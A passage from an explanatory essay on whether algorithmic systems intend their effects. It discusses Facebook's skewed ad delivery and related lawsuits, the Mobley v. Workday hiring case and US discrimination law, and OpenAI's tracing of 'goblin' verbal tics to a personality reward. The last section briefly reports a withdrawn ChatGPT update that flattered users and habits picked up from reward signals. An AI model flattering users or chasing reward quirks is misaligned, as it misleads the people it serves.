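It is also unclear what X should have optimized instead of engagement. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed that ranked the same posts by what participants said they wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it removed posts from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The simulation had only about twenty posts per person to rank, and the engagement formula had selected half of them, so a platform with millions to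 choose from might do better.

The ranking system does not need anger as a goal for any of this to happen, and by Patrick Butlin's test it does not seem to have goals at all. Its models learn much as AlexNet did, by comparing a prediction with what the user then did. Their predictions influence which posts people see next, and so what later training data contain, but nothing in the published design rewards a prediction for making Ruth angrier next week. The company's account of the fix is consistent with this. Bier says ragebait fell after engineers changed the value of one kind of reply, and there is no report that the system then began promoting provocative posts in another way.

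## Facebook's ad delivery: skewed audiences that advertisers did not choose

Facebook predicts who will click on an ad much as X predicts who will reply to a post. The prediction matters more when the ad is for a job or a home, because US law prohibits discrimination in advertising for both. Since 2019, researchers have bought job and housing ads and found that some went mostly to men, mostly to women or mostly to Black users, even though the researchers had asked Facebook for broad audiences. Nobody has produced evidence that anyone at Facebook chose the skewed audiences.

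### How an ad finds its audience

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) brought a *Charge of Discrimination* against Facebook on 28 March 2019. The charge divides Facebook's advertising process into two stages. In the targeting stage, the advertiser defines an *eligible audience*, such as all adults in North Carolina. In the delivery stage, Facebook alone picks the *actual audience*, the eligible users who see the ad.

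Facebook makes that choice through an auction, which it runs each time it has space to show somebody an ad. The highest bid does not necessarily win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the competing ads:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and the platform bids for them.

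Suppose a sawmill advertising a job and a shoe shop both want to reach every adult in a town. The sawmill bids $3 per click and the shop bids $2, and their ads have equal quality scores. The models predict that Tom has a 2 percent chance of clicking on the sawmill's ad and Dana a 1 percent chance, and that each has a 2 percent chance of clicking on the shop's. The auction multiplies each bid by the predicted chance of a click, so the sawmill wins the auction for Tom by $0.06 to $0.04 and loses the auction for Dana by $0.03 to $0.04. In this invented example, a difference of one percentage point determines which of them sees the job ad. If the predictions for most men in the town resemble Tom's and those for most women resemble Dana's, the job ad will reach mostly men.

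Ad prices can also skew who sees an ad. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran the same ad, targeted at the same audience, with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The people who saw it were over 55 percent male at very low budgets and under 45 percent male at high ones, probably because other advertisers compete harder to reach women, so a small budget loses more of the auctions for them. On a help page archived in September 2016 and quoted by HUD, Facebook told advertisers that if men offered more and cheaper opportunities, the system would "automatically spend more" of the budget on men.

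### Identical targeting, different audiences

Ali and colleagues tested how an ad's content affects its delivery by advertising eleven kinds of job, from doctor to taxi driver. Each job had five versions of its ad with different pictures. All the ads ran for 24 hours at the same time, with the same budget, target audience and bidding strategy, and each linked to real vacancies.

Facebook reports the gender of the people an ad reaches but not their race, so the researchers had to infer race from location. They took North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, and built an audience in which white voters lived in one group of media markets and Black voters in another. They could then use Facebook's report of where people saw an ad to estimate the racial makeup of the people it reached.

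The audience for the lumber worker ads was over 90 percent male and over 70 percent white, while the audience for the janitor ads was over 65 percent female and over 75 percent Black. In the most extreme cases, an ad for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85 percent female, and one for taxi drivers reached an audience that was 75 percent Black. Housing ads showed little skew by gender, but the estimated share of Black users in their audiences ranged from 51 percent to over 72 percent. The audience for a generic ad with no housing content was also about 72 percent Black, so the evidence of skew is how much the ads differed from each other, not how far any one of them was from an even split.

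The content of the ads must have caused these gaps. Competition from other advertisers cannot explain them, because all the job ads faced the same competitors for the same people. The researchers caution that they measured only their own ads, and that other companies' ads for lumber workers might reach a different mix of people.

### The images that people could not see

An ad's content can affect who sees it in two ways. Facebook might show a new ad to a mixed group, find that men click on it more, and then show it to more men. Or its software might examine the ad and predict who will be interested before anyone has responded.

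Ali and colleagues began to separate these explanations by running a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad. The bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was over 75 percent male, and the cosmetics ad reached one that was over 90 percent female. Removing parts of the ads showed that the picture produced most of the skew. The skew appeared at the start of the run, before the system had many viewer responses to learn from. In another test, the researchers swapped the two ads' pictures after six and a half hours. Within an hour the gender proportions had reversed, although men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before.

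The strongest test used images that people could not see. The researchers chose five images likely to interest men and five likely to interest women, and made a 98 percent transparent copy of each. They showed the ads to themselves and confirmed that a viewer saw only a white square, although the file still contained the image. They then ran the ten originals, the ten transparent copies and five plain white images at the same time, with identical text, links and bidding.

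Among all US users, ads with masculine images reached audiences that were about 58 percent male, compared with about 44 percent for feminine images. The transparent copies showed the same skew, with no detectable difference from the visible originals. Viewers' reactions to the pictures could not have caused the skew in the transparent ads, because those ads all looked the same to viewers. Timing, budget and competition were equal, and the gap was too large to be chance. The only remaining difference was data in the image files that software could read but people could not see. Facebook was therefore almost certainly classifying the images automatically and using the result to choose who saw the ads.

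The test rules out users' reactions to these particular ads as the cause of the skew. Facebook's predictions draw on records of past behaviour, so the skew most likely comes from how earlier users reacted to earlier ads, which the test does not rule out. The test also does not show how the classifier works. The transparent images did not advertise jobs, so applying the result to the lumber and janitor ads is an inference, though a reasonable one.

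### Skew that qualifications do not explain

An ad for lumber workers may reach mostly men only because Facebook is showing it to qualified people, and more men than women have worked in forestry. US law allows employers to target ads by qualification but not by gender. The 2019 experiments could not show which of the two caused the skew, because the jobs they compared required different skills.

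*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) controls for qualifications by comparing simultaneous ads for similar jobs at two companies, one of which employs mostly men and the other mostly women. Suppose two firms both want delivery drivers. The same people are qualified for both jobs, so a platform that matched ads to qualifications would show them to similar audiences. If the ad from the firm with more male drivers reaches more men, the platform is reproducing the gender split in the existing workforce.

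The researchers found a gender skew in job ad delivery on Facebook that qualifications could not justify, but they did not find one on LinkedIn. This does not prove that LinkedIn has no skew, but it weakens the idea that any platform selling job ads must produce one. The method cannot show whether Facebook's skew came from optimizing for engagement or from biased training data, though the effect on people who never see the ad is the same either way.

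### The housing case

HUD charged Facebook with breaking the Fair Housing Act six days before the first version of the 2019 study appeared. HUD argued that by grouping users according to the pages they liked, Facebook inevitably recreated groups defined by race, sex and other protected traits, and that its mechanisms "function just like an advertiser who intentionally targets or excludes users". Facebook responded that HUD had no evidence that its delivery system created discrimination. In 2019, under a settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or postcode. Ali and colleagues pointed out that these limits do not apply to delivery and could increase its influence, because advertisers would have to start with larger audiences.

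The U.S. Department of Justice took the case to court on 21 June 2022, after Facebook's parent company had renamed itself Meta. Its complaint, *United States of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2022), alleges that the company knew such algorithms could discriminate and kept using them. A press release, *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, explains that the department alleged both disparate treatment, which requires intent, and disparate impact, which does not. The department based its claim of intent on how Meta classified its users and designed its algorithms, and did not need a memo asking for segregated audiences.

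No court ruled on that argument, because the two sides settled the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing (Claims Journal, 2022) and paid $115,054, the largest penalty the Act allowed. The penalty equalled about half a minute of Meta's 2021 advertising revenue, which the complaint puts at $114.9 billion. The more important term of the settlement required Meta to change how it delivered housing ads.

### The system that corrects the audience

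Meta's Variance Reduction System compares the people who see a housing ad with the people who could have seen it. For each group, it calculates the share of the ad's *impressions* (the times Facebook displays the ad) that went to that group. It compares this with the group's share of all the ads that eligible users saw over the previous 30 days. The variance is half the sum of the differences. If men and women each make up half of the eligible total but the ad's impressions go 40 percent to men and 60 percent to women, then

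variance = ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1,

which means that 10 percent of the impressions would have to move from women to men. The system measures the variance repeatedly while the ad runs and raises or lowers the bids for different users to reduce it. For housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta agreed to keep the variance at or below 10 percent for 91.7 percent of ads by gender and 81 percent by estimated race.

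The part that adjusts the bids works from a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance, and does not receive any individual's race or gender. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if the system succeeds, the end effect is the same as using those traits directly. This also applies to the original skew. Software can sort people by race without a column labelled "race", so the lack of one is little evidence of whether a result was intended.

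Measuring the result still requires demographic data. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, and it omits users of unknown gender from the gender calculation. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examines how to reduce delivery skew when demographic data is missing.

Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of the system on real ads. They ran 36 pairs of ads for things such as golf, hair products and college courses, declaring one ad in each pair as housing so that the correction would apply. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10 percent without the correction and below 10 percent with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5 percent. Gender variance was mostly low even without the correction. The researchers had to estimate the target mix by averaging the corrected ads, which makes the system look somewhat better than it is. Still, ads as different as golf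 and hair products ended up with similar audiences, which would be hard to explain if the correction did nothing.

The correction also reduced the number of people an ad reached by about 10 percent on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by about 12 percent. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, the gap between the two groups narrowed, but both groups saw the ad less often. An alternative that splits an ad's budget reached more people in every group at lower cost, which suggests that these losses came from Meta's implementation rather than from trying to balance audiences.

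The settlement's measure has two weaknesses. An ad that Facebook shows once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. The targets also count small and large ads equally. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, leaving out the largest 19 percent would exempt 79 percent of impressions. Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta exploited either gap, but the outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, would have had trouble noticing if it had. Meta paid the firm, which ran no test ads and checked calculations on data that Meta supplied. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case lists five of the firm's reports, the last from late 2024. In a January 2023 letter to the court, the U.S. government said the settlement would end on 27 June 2026.

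### Ads outside the settlement

When it settled, Meta said it also planned to use the method for job and credit ads, according to The Washington Times (2022). Imana and colleagues tested this by declaring the hair product ad under different categories. Its audience was 60 to 65 percent Black with no correction, 43 to 44 percent when they declared it as a housing ad, and 55 to 60 percent when they declared it as a job or credit ad. The comparison used only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta's correction is much weaker where no settlement requires it.

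People have also sued over ads that the settlement did not cover. In 2023 a California appeals court let a lawsuit over the targeting and delivery of insurance ads proceed. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organization, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., on 11 February 2025. It alleges that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users and ads for public colleges towards white users.

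Equal Rights Center's *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) also makes a consumer protection claim that Meta promises users relevant ads but bases delivery on race. Relevance is Meta's usual defence, and the claim makes it part of the accusation. On 24 July 2025 the court refused to dismiss any part of the case, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*. The court called the alleged conduct "archetypal" discrimination, according to Brody's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (2025). At that stage a court asks whether the allegations would break the law if they were true, so the ruling does not establish that Meta steered the ads.

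### Who designed the skew

In the experiments, the same targeting choices produced very different audiences. This contradicts Facebook's argument in an earlier lawsuit that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". Advertisers do choose the picture, but a sawmill that uses a photograph of a logger is not asking Facebook to leave women out. HUD alleged that advertisers could not easily correct the problem, because the system might not deliver the ad at all if they targeted the missing group.

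Facebook chose to optimize for clicks and other actions, and its models learned from users' behaviour who was likely to take those actions. Nobody had to decide that ads for lumber jobs should go to men. On this account, the skew was an emergent tendency of a system designed for a different objective.

The U.S. Department of Justice described the system differently, arguing that if a protected trait helps to predict engagement, the algorithms "are designed to determine relevance based, in part, on that characteristic". A company that gives its models data on sex and trains them to use whatever predicts clicks has decided to use sex whenever it predicts clicks. This is a good argument that Facebook designed the use of the trait, but a weaker argument that it designed the resulting audiences, because the same training objective would have sent the lumber ads to women if the models had predicted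 more clicks from women.

The delivery system does not appear to pursue a male or female audience as a goal. When the researchers swapped the pictures, delivery shifted away from the earlier audience to match the system's new prediction. The Variance Reduction System comes closer to pursuing a goal, since it measures the audience it has produced and keeps correcting it. Meta intended the audience to be balanced, so balance is a designed objective whether or not the software has a goal in Butlin's sense.

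The evidence about what Facebook knew is better. Its 2016 help page shows that it understood how prices could favour one gender. By 2019 it had also read the study by Ali and colleagues, who report changing their graph labels at Facebook's request. The skew was a foreseen side effect from then on, at the latest. Even if Facebook knew only of the general tendency, it could have checked what happened to any particular landlord's ad, because it already collected the gender of each ad's audience and reported it to the advertiser.

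Meta did not change its delivery of housing ads to correct the skew until the government sued. It now has a working correction for job ads but seems to apply it only lightly. If the hair product test is representative, the company has chosen how much of the skew to leave in place, even if nobody there wants any skew.

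## Mobley v. Workday: how discrimination law separates intent from impact

When someone sees a job ad and applies, a second program may compare the application with the job description and grade it for the employer. Workday, a California company, sells widely used software of this kind. Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him by race, age and disability. According to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the suit was the first to broadly target the algorithms behind AI screening software.

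In 2024 the court dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but let him pursue the claim that its software had a discriminatory effect. The two claims rested on largely the same facts but had different outcomes because US law has separate tests for intent and effect.

### The claim against Workday

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarizes Mobley's allegations. He is a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, and he has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without success. One was at Hewlett Packard, where he says he was already doing equivalent work as a contractor. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50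 a.m.

According to Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), the plaintiffs allege, and Workday disputes, that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff. If the plaintiffs are right, the tools could become biased without anyone intending it. As KEYT explains, a tool that learns from a mostly white or male workforce may infer that good candidates share those traits. Workday told HR Dive (2026) that its tools are not trained to use or even identify race, age or disability. A tool could still learn to score applicants lower for attending Morehouse, a historically Black college, or for graduating in 1995, which suggests their age.

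Workday also argued that the law did not apply to it because it only sells software and its customers make the decisions. US employment discrimination statutes cover employers and their agents. Judge Rita Lin ruled on 12 July 2024 that a company becomes an agent when employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. The maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out older workers is not an agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Lin held that Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, were part of the hiring decision. It made no difference whether a person or a program did the work, so she did not need to consider whether the software had its own goals.

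Mobley argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects. Lin held that awareness was not enough to show intent and dismissed the intentional discrimination claims, though Mobley may ask to restore them if discovery, the evidence-gathering stage, reveals a discriminatory purpose. She allowed the claims about effects because of the number and timing of the rejections, the alleged bias in the training data, and published research on similar tools.

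That ruling was on whether the allegations were plausible, and the rejections alone would be weak proof. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application independently had that chance of success, a person who sent 100 would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being rejected every time. But one person's applications are not independent, because the same résumé goes to every employer. People who get an offer also tend to stop applying, so those who reach 100 applications are more likely to have had poor chances from the start. One man's record also cannot be used to separate the effect of his race from that of his age or anything else on his résumé, because doing so requires comparing groups.

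### Disparate treatment: "because of" or "in spite of"

*Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected trait, and a plaintiff has to prove intent. The Supreme Court explained what kind of intent in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked all veterans who passed a civil service exam above all nonveterans. Helen Feeney, a nonveteran, earned one of the top scores on a 1973 exam, but the state placed her behind 12 male veterans, 11 of whom had scored lower. More than 98 percent of the state's veterans were men, so legislators must have known whom the rule would help.

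The Court upheld the rule, holding that a discriminatory purpose requires the decision-maker to have "selected or reaffirmed" a course of action at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A foreseen side effect therefore does not count as intentional discrimination. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts apply similar reasoning to employment statutes, and Lin relied on an appeals court ruling to the same effect.

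Few employers write down an intent to discriminate, so courts usually infer it. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Supreme Court listed factors to examine, including the size of the impact, the events leading up to the decision, departures from normal procedure and what decision-makers said at the time. An applicant can also start by showing that they were qualified and that the employer rejected them but treated similar people outside their group better. The employer must then give a lawful reason, and the applicant can try to show that it is a pretext.

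Foreseeability can support an inference of intent. The *Feeney* Court accepted that when harm to a group is inevitable, a judge may strongly suspect that somebody wanted it, but warned that "an inference is a working tool, not a synonym for proof". The veterans' rule clearly had another purpose and also disadvantaged many men who had not served.

### Disparate impact: effects without intent

*Disparate impact* means unjustified harm to a protected group from a neutral practice, whatever the intent. The doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Before the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect, Duke Power let Black employees at a North Carolina plant work only in its lowest-paid department. Afterwards, it required a high school diploma or passing scores on two general tests to transfer to better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school,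 compared with 12 percent of Black men. White employees hired before the diploma rule were doing those jobs well without diplomas.

The lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose behind the requirements, and the Supreme Court left that finding in place. It ruled against Duke Power anyway, because Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". The company had not shown that its requirements measured the ability to do the work.

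*Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* describes the three steps of proof that courts now use:

1. The plaintiff identifies a specific neutral practice that has a statistically significant impact on a protected group.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that meets the employer's needs without the significant impact, and that the employer refused to adopt.

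Employers have an easier defence against age claims, where they only have to show that the practice rested on a reasonable factor other than age.

For the first step, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978. Under the *four-fifths rule*, they generally treat a selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group that is below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply to a chain of garden centres, and its screening tool passes 240 of the men and 112 of the women. The men's selection rate is 40 percent and the women's is 28 percent, so

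28% ÷ 40% = 0.70,

which is below 0.80. The tool would have had to pass 16 more women to reach the threshold.

The rule does not account for sample size. If the tool had passed 40 of 100 men and 7 of 25 women, the ratio would still be 0.70, but a gap that large could easily arise by chance. With a very large sample, the rule can miss a gap that chance could not explain. If 600,000 men and 400,000 women applied and the tool passed 40 percent of the men and 36 percent of the women, the ratio would be 0.90, which satisfies the rule, but the tool would pass 16,000 fewer women than it would at the men's rate. Courts therefore also consider statistical significance, which matters for a company that handles as many applications as Workday does.

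### How the two tests treat a biased proxy

In discrimination law, "proxy" often means a neutral-looking feature that stands in for a protected trait. Hilke Schellmann, who wrote *The Algorithm*, a book about AI in hiring, describes a tool that gave résumés more credit for the word "baseball" than for "softball", a sport that more women play. If the garden centres' tool does the same, and this produces the gap between 40 and 28 percent, the chain's legal position depends partly on how the preference arose and what managers did about it.

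| | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| **The tool learned the preference from past hires, and nobody noticed.** | The claim fails because nobody intended the result. | The claim can succeed unless the chain shows that the preference helps it find people who do the job well. |
| **A manager who wanted fewer women told engineers to reward "baseball".** | The claim can succeed if the plaintiffs prove why the manager chose the word. | The claim can succeed on the same figures, without proof of the manager's reasons. |
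| **An analyst reported the gap in March, and the chain kept the tool because it saved time.** | Under *Feeney* the claim fails, unless the chain kept the tool partly because it favoured men. | The claim can succeed as in the first row, and the chain's position is worse if it refused an equally useful tool with a smaller gap. |

At a hearing, Lin raised a version of the second case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers who buy it. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that apparently nobody would be liable for it unless the law covered vendors as agents.

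In the third case, the chain must decide after the March report whether to keep using the tool. *Feeney* covers a decision to reaffirm a policy as well as the original decision, so a tool that began with an emergent tendency can become a means of intentional discrimination if managers keep it for its effect on women. Correcting the gap also carries legal risks. Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, forbids employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court ruled against the city in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The chain would be safer removing the tool's preference for "baseball" than adding points to women's scores.

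Proving intent also affects what plaintiffs can recover. Under Title VII, victims of intentional discrimination can seek compensatory and punitive damages. Those who prove only disparate impact can recover lost pay and get a court order to change the practice.

### The search for evidence, 2025 to 2026

On 16 May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a *collective action*, a lawsuit that people with similar claims can choose to join, for applicants aged 40 and over. Workday argued that there was no common policy because each employer decides whether and how to use its AI features. Lin held that using Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" could be a common policy. Workday also denied that its software made recommendations, but Lin pointed to evidence that it classed candidates as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to Labor and Employment Law Insights.

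Workday said its system had rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, and warned that hundreds of millions of people might need notice of the case. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports. The standard at this stage is low, and she did not decide whether the software disadvantages older people.

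Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, bring impact claims. Two federal appeals courts had agreed, but Lin rejected the argument on 6 March 2026. According to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026), she refused in early July to let Workday appeal immediately, because an appeal would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation".

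In March Lin also dismissed the disability claim of a cancer survivor with asthma, because the complaint did not explain how the software discriminated against people with physical disabilities. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the lawyer Heather Bussing doubted that a screening tool could detect either condition. The plaintiffs amended their complaint to allege that software can infer poor health from medical leave and from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. On 22 June Lin let that claim proceed (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). She also allowed claims under California law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from that state. She dismissed a new claim of bias against an Asian American applicant because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

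A 29 May discovery ruling may matter more to whether the plaintiffs can prove their case. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied their request for the results of Workday's own bias tests, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. But she ordered Workday to produce reports on the makeup of its own workforce (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday uses the same tools for its own hiring, so the reports could help show whether it knew about disparities. Under *Feeney*, that knowledge would not prove intent, but it could establish that the disparities were a foreseen side effect.

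The plaintiffs asked Lin on 14 September to certify the case as a class action. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those people. It also argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery did not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Without age data, nobody can calculate the selection rates that the first step of an impact case requires.

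Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' written statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. But these statements are a poor sample for measuring the feature's effect. They come from people who joined a lawsuit about rejection, so they would mostly describe rejections at both kinds of employer even if the tools were biased. It would be more useful to compare all applicants at both kinds of employer and see whether the gap in outcomes between older and younger people is wider where the feature is on. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

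### Whether algorithms make intent easier to prove

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that software can make discrimination easier to detect. A manager who rejects an applicant may lie about the reason or not know it. Someone who builds a screening algorithm has to choose what it predicts, which data it learns from and which features it considers, and each choice can leave a record. Investigators can also rerun the program with one thing changed. For example, they could submit Mobley's résumé with a different college or without the graduation date and see whether the score changed. Nobody can reliably repeat that experiment on a human recruiter. The argument depends on rules that require companies to keep these records and let investigators examine them.

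Barocas and Selbst are more pessimistic in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). They describe how bias can enter a model, for example through the definition of a good employee, unrepresentative training data or features that correlate with a protected trait. Someone could use any of these deliberately to hide discrimination, but they can all happen by accident, and then there is no intent to find. The impact test may not help much either, because an employer can argue that a model is job-related if it accurately predicts what the employer reasonably cares about, even when past discrimination shaped the data.

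The two positions are compatible, because better records help reveal intent only where someone had it. So far, Mobley's case fits Barocas and Selbst's position better, since no public evidence shows that Workday wanted to exclude anyone. The case is a poor test of Kleinberg and colleagues' claim, because the plaintiffs lack much of the access that claim requires. Even if they had it, rerunning Mobley's résumé through the software might show that listing Morehouse lowered his score, but not why the designers allowed it to.

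### Direct discrimination without intent in UK law

In the UK, *direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait. The wording resembles *Feeney*, but British courts do not require a discriminatory motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mr James had to pay and his wife did not, although both were 61. The council wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that it had directly discriminated by sex because the pension age it used differed for men and women.

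Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth apply this reasoning to software in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023). They argue that if a program learns a criterion that corresponds exactly to a protected trait, using that criterion can be direct discrimination even if nobody chose it or knew about it. The classification matters because an employer can justify indirect discrimination, the UK counterpart of disparate impact, as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, but generally cannot justify direct discrimination that way unless it is based on age.

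The exact-match argument works only for very close proxies. Plenty of men do not play baseball and some women do, so the garden centres' tool would still discriminate indirectly. A tool that marked applicants down for attending Morehouse would affect only men, but not all of them would be Black, as the college's top graduate in 2008 was white. The argument is therefore weaker for race, the basis of Mobley's complaint.

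### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, supported Mobley against the motion to dismiss that Lin decided in July 2024. It cited its guidance on AI in hiring, which it later deleted. On 23 April 2025, about three weeks before Lin certified the age collective, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allows. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. That December the U.S. Department of Justice, which had pleaded both theories against Meta in 2022, repealed its rules applying the impact test to organizations that receive federal money.

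Congress wrote the impact test into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue. Lin's 2026 rulings allowed Mobley's impact claims to proceed after the agencies had changed their position. In March she gave weight to the EEOC's long-standing view that the age statute protects applicants. States can also set their own rules. Texas's AI statute requires intent, while Colorado's 2024 law also covered unintended discrimination.

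Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicted that the federal government would bring few or no new disparate impact cases, and that state agencies and private plaintiffs would bring more. Private plaintiffs will find such cases harder to build because, unlike the EEOC, they can't demand an employer's hiring records before suing.

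## OpenAI's creature words and flattery: tracing habits to rewards

Mobley's lawyers lack most of the records that could explain Workday's software, but OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had all of its own records when it investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins. One "little goblin" in an answer did no harm, but the habit grew from one model to the next, and nobody at the company had asked for it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful style.

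A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn a ChatGPT update because it flattered users, and the company partly blamed a reward signal for that too. Although the flattery mattered far more, OpenAI published much better evidence about the goblins.

### From a word count to a reward

The investigation began in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, so staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both words in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

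ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so random variation is unlikely to explain a rise that large. But counts from before and after a launch cannot separate a change in the model from a change in what people were asking about. OpenAI also did not publish how common the words were originally, though staff did not find the level alarming at the time.

Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time staff found that they were concentrated in one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Choosing "Nerdy" added a system prompt that told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its "goblin" mentions. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives

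(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78,

so a mention was about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it.

OpenAI took this as evidence against a broad internet fashion for goblins, which would have affected all the personalities more evenly. The figures also fit two other explanations. A model instructed to be playful may bring up folklore without any special training, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more questions about fantasy games. Neither explains well why mentions kept rising from one model to the next, and OpenAI began to suspect the training that teaches its models to adopt a personality.

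OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that its models had produced during reinforcement learning. Each comparison set answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" against answers to the same task without those words. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets that staff examined. Because the compared answers responded to the same task, differences in what users ask about cannot explain the gap.

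Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If the reward had been unrelated to creatures, about half the datasets should have favoured them. OpenAI did not say how many datasets it examined, but the smallest number that gives 76.2 percent is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. If the datasets were independent, chance alone would produce at least 16 out of 21 only about 1.3 percent of the time, and the same percentage would be even less likely with more datasets. The traffic figures had already made this signal suspect, so it is less likely to be an oddity found by luck in a search through many signals.

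The comparison does not prove that the reward favoured the words themselves. Answers that mentioned goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful overall. Staff could have tested this by changing "goblin" to "glitch" in the same answers and scoring them again, but OpenAI does not report doing so. Either way, the model would learn to mention goblins, because training makes everything in a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that did not raise the score. The company later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. That range fits a reward for whimsical metaphors better than a reward for one word.

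### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy setting

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the "goblin" mentions came from conversations without it. To find out why, staff tracked mentions during training in samples with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. As an invented example, mentions might have tripled from 30 to 90 per thousand answers with the prompt and from 0.4 to 1.2 per thousand without it.

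The prompt alone cannot have caused this, because it affects only conversations that include it. But the two figures may have risen together because of a common cause, such as another reward that favoured whimsical writing everywhere. A stronger test would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward and compare the results. OpenAI reports no such experiment and is suitably cautious, saying the evidence "suggests" that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training.

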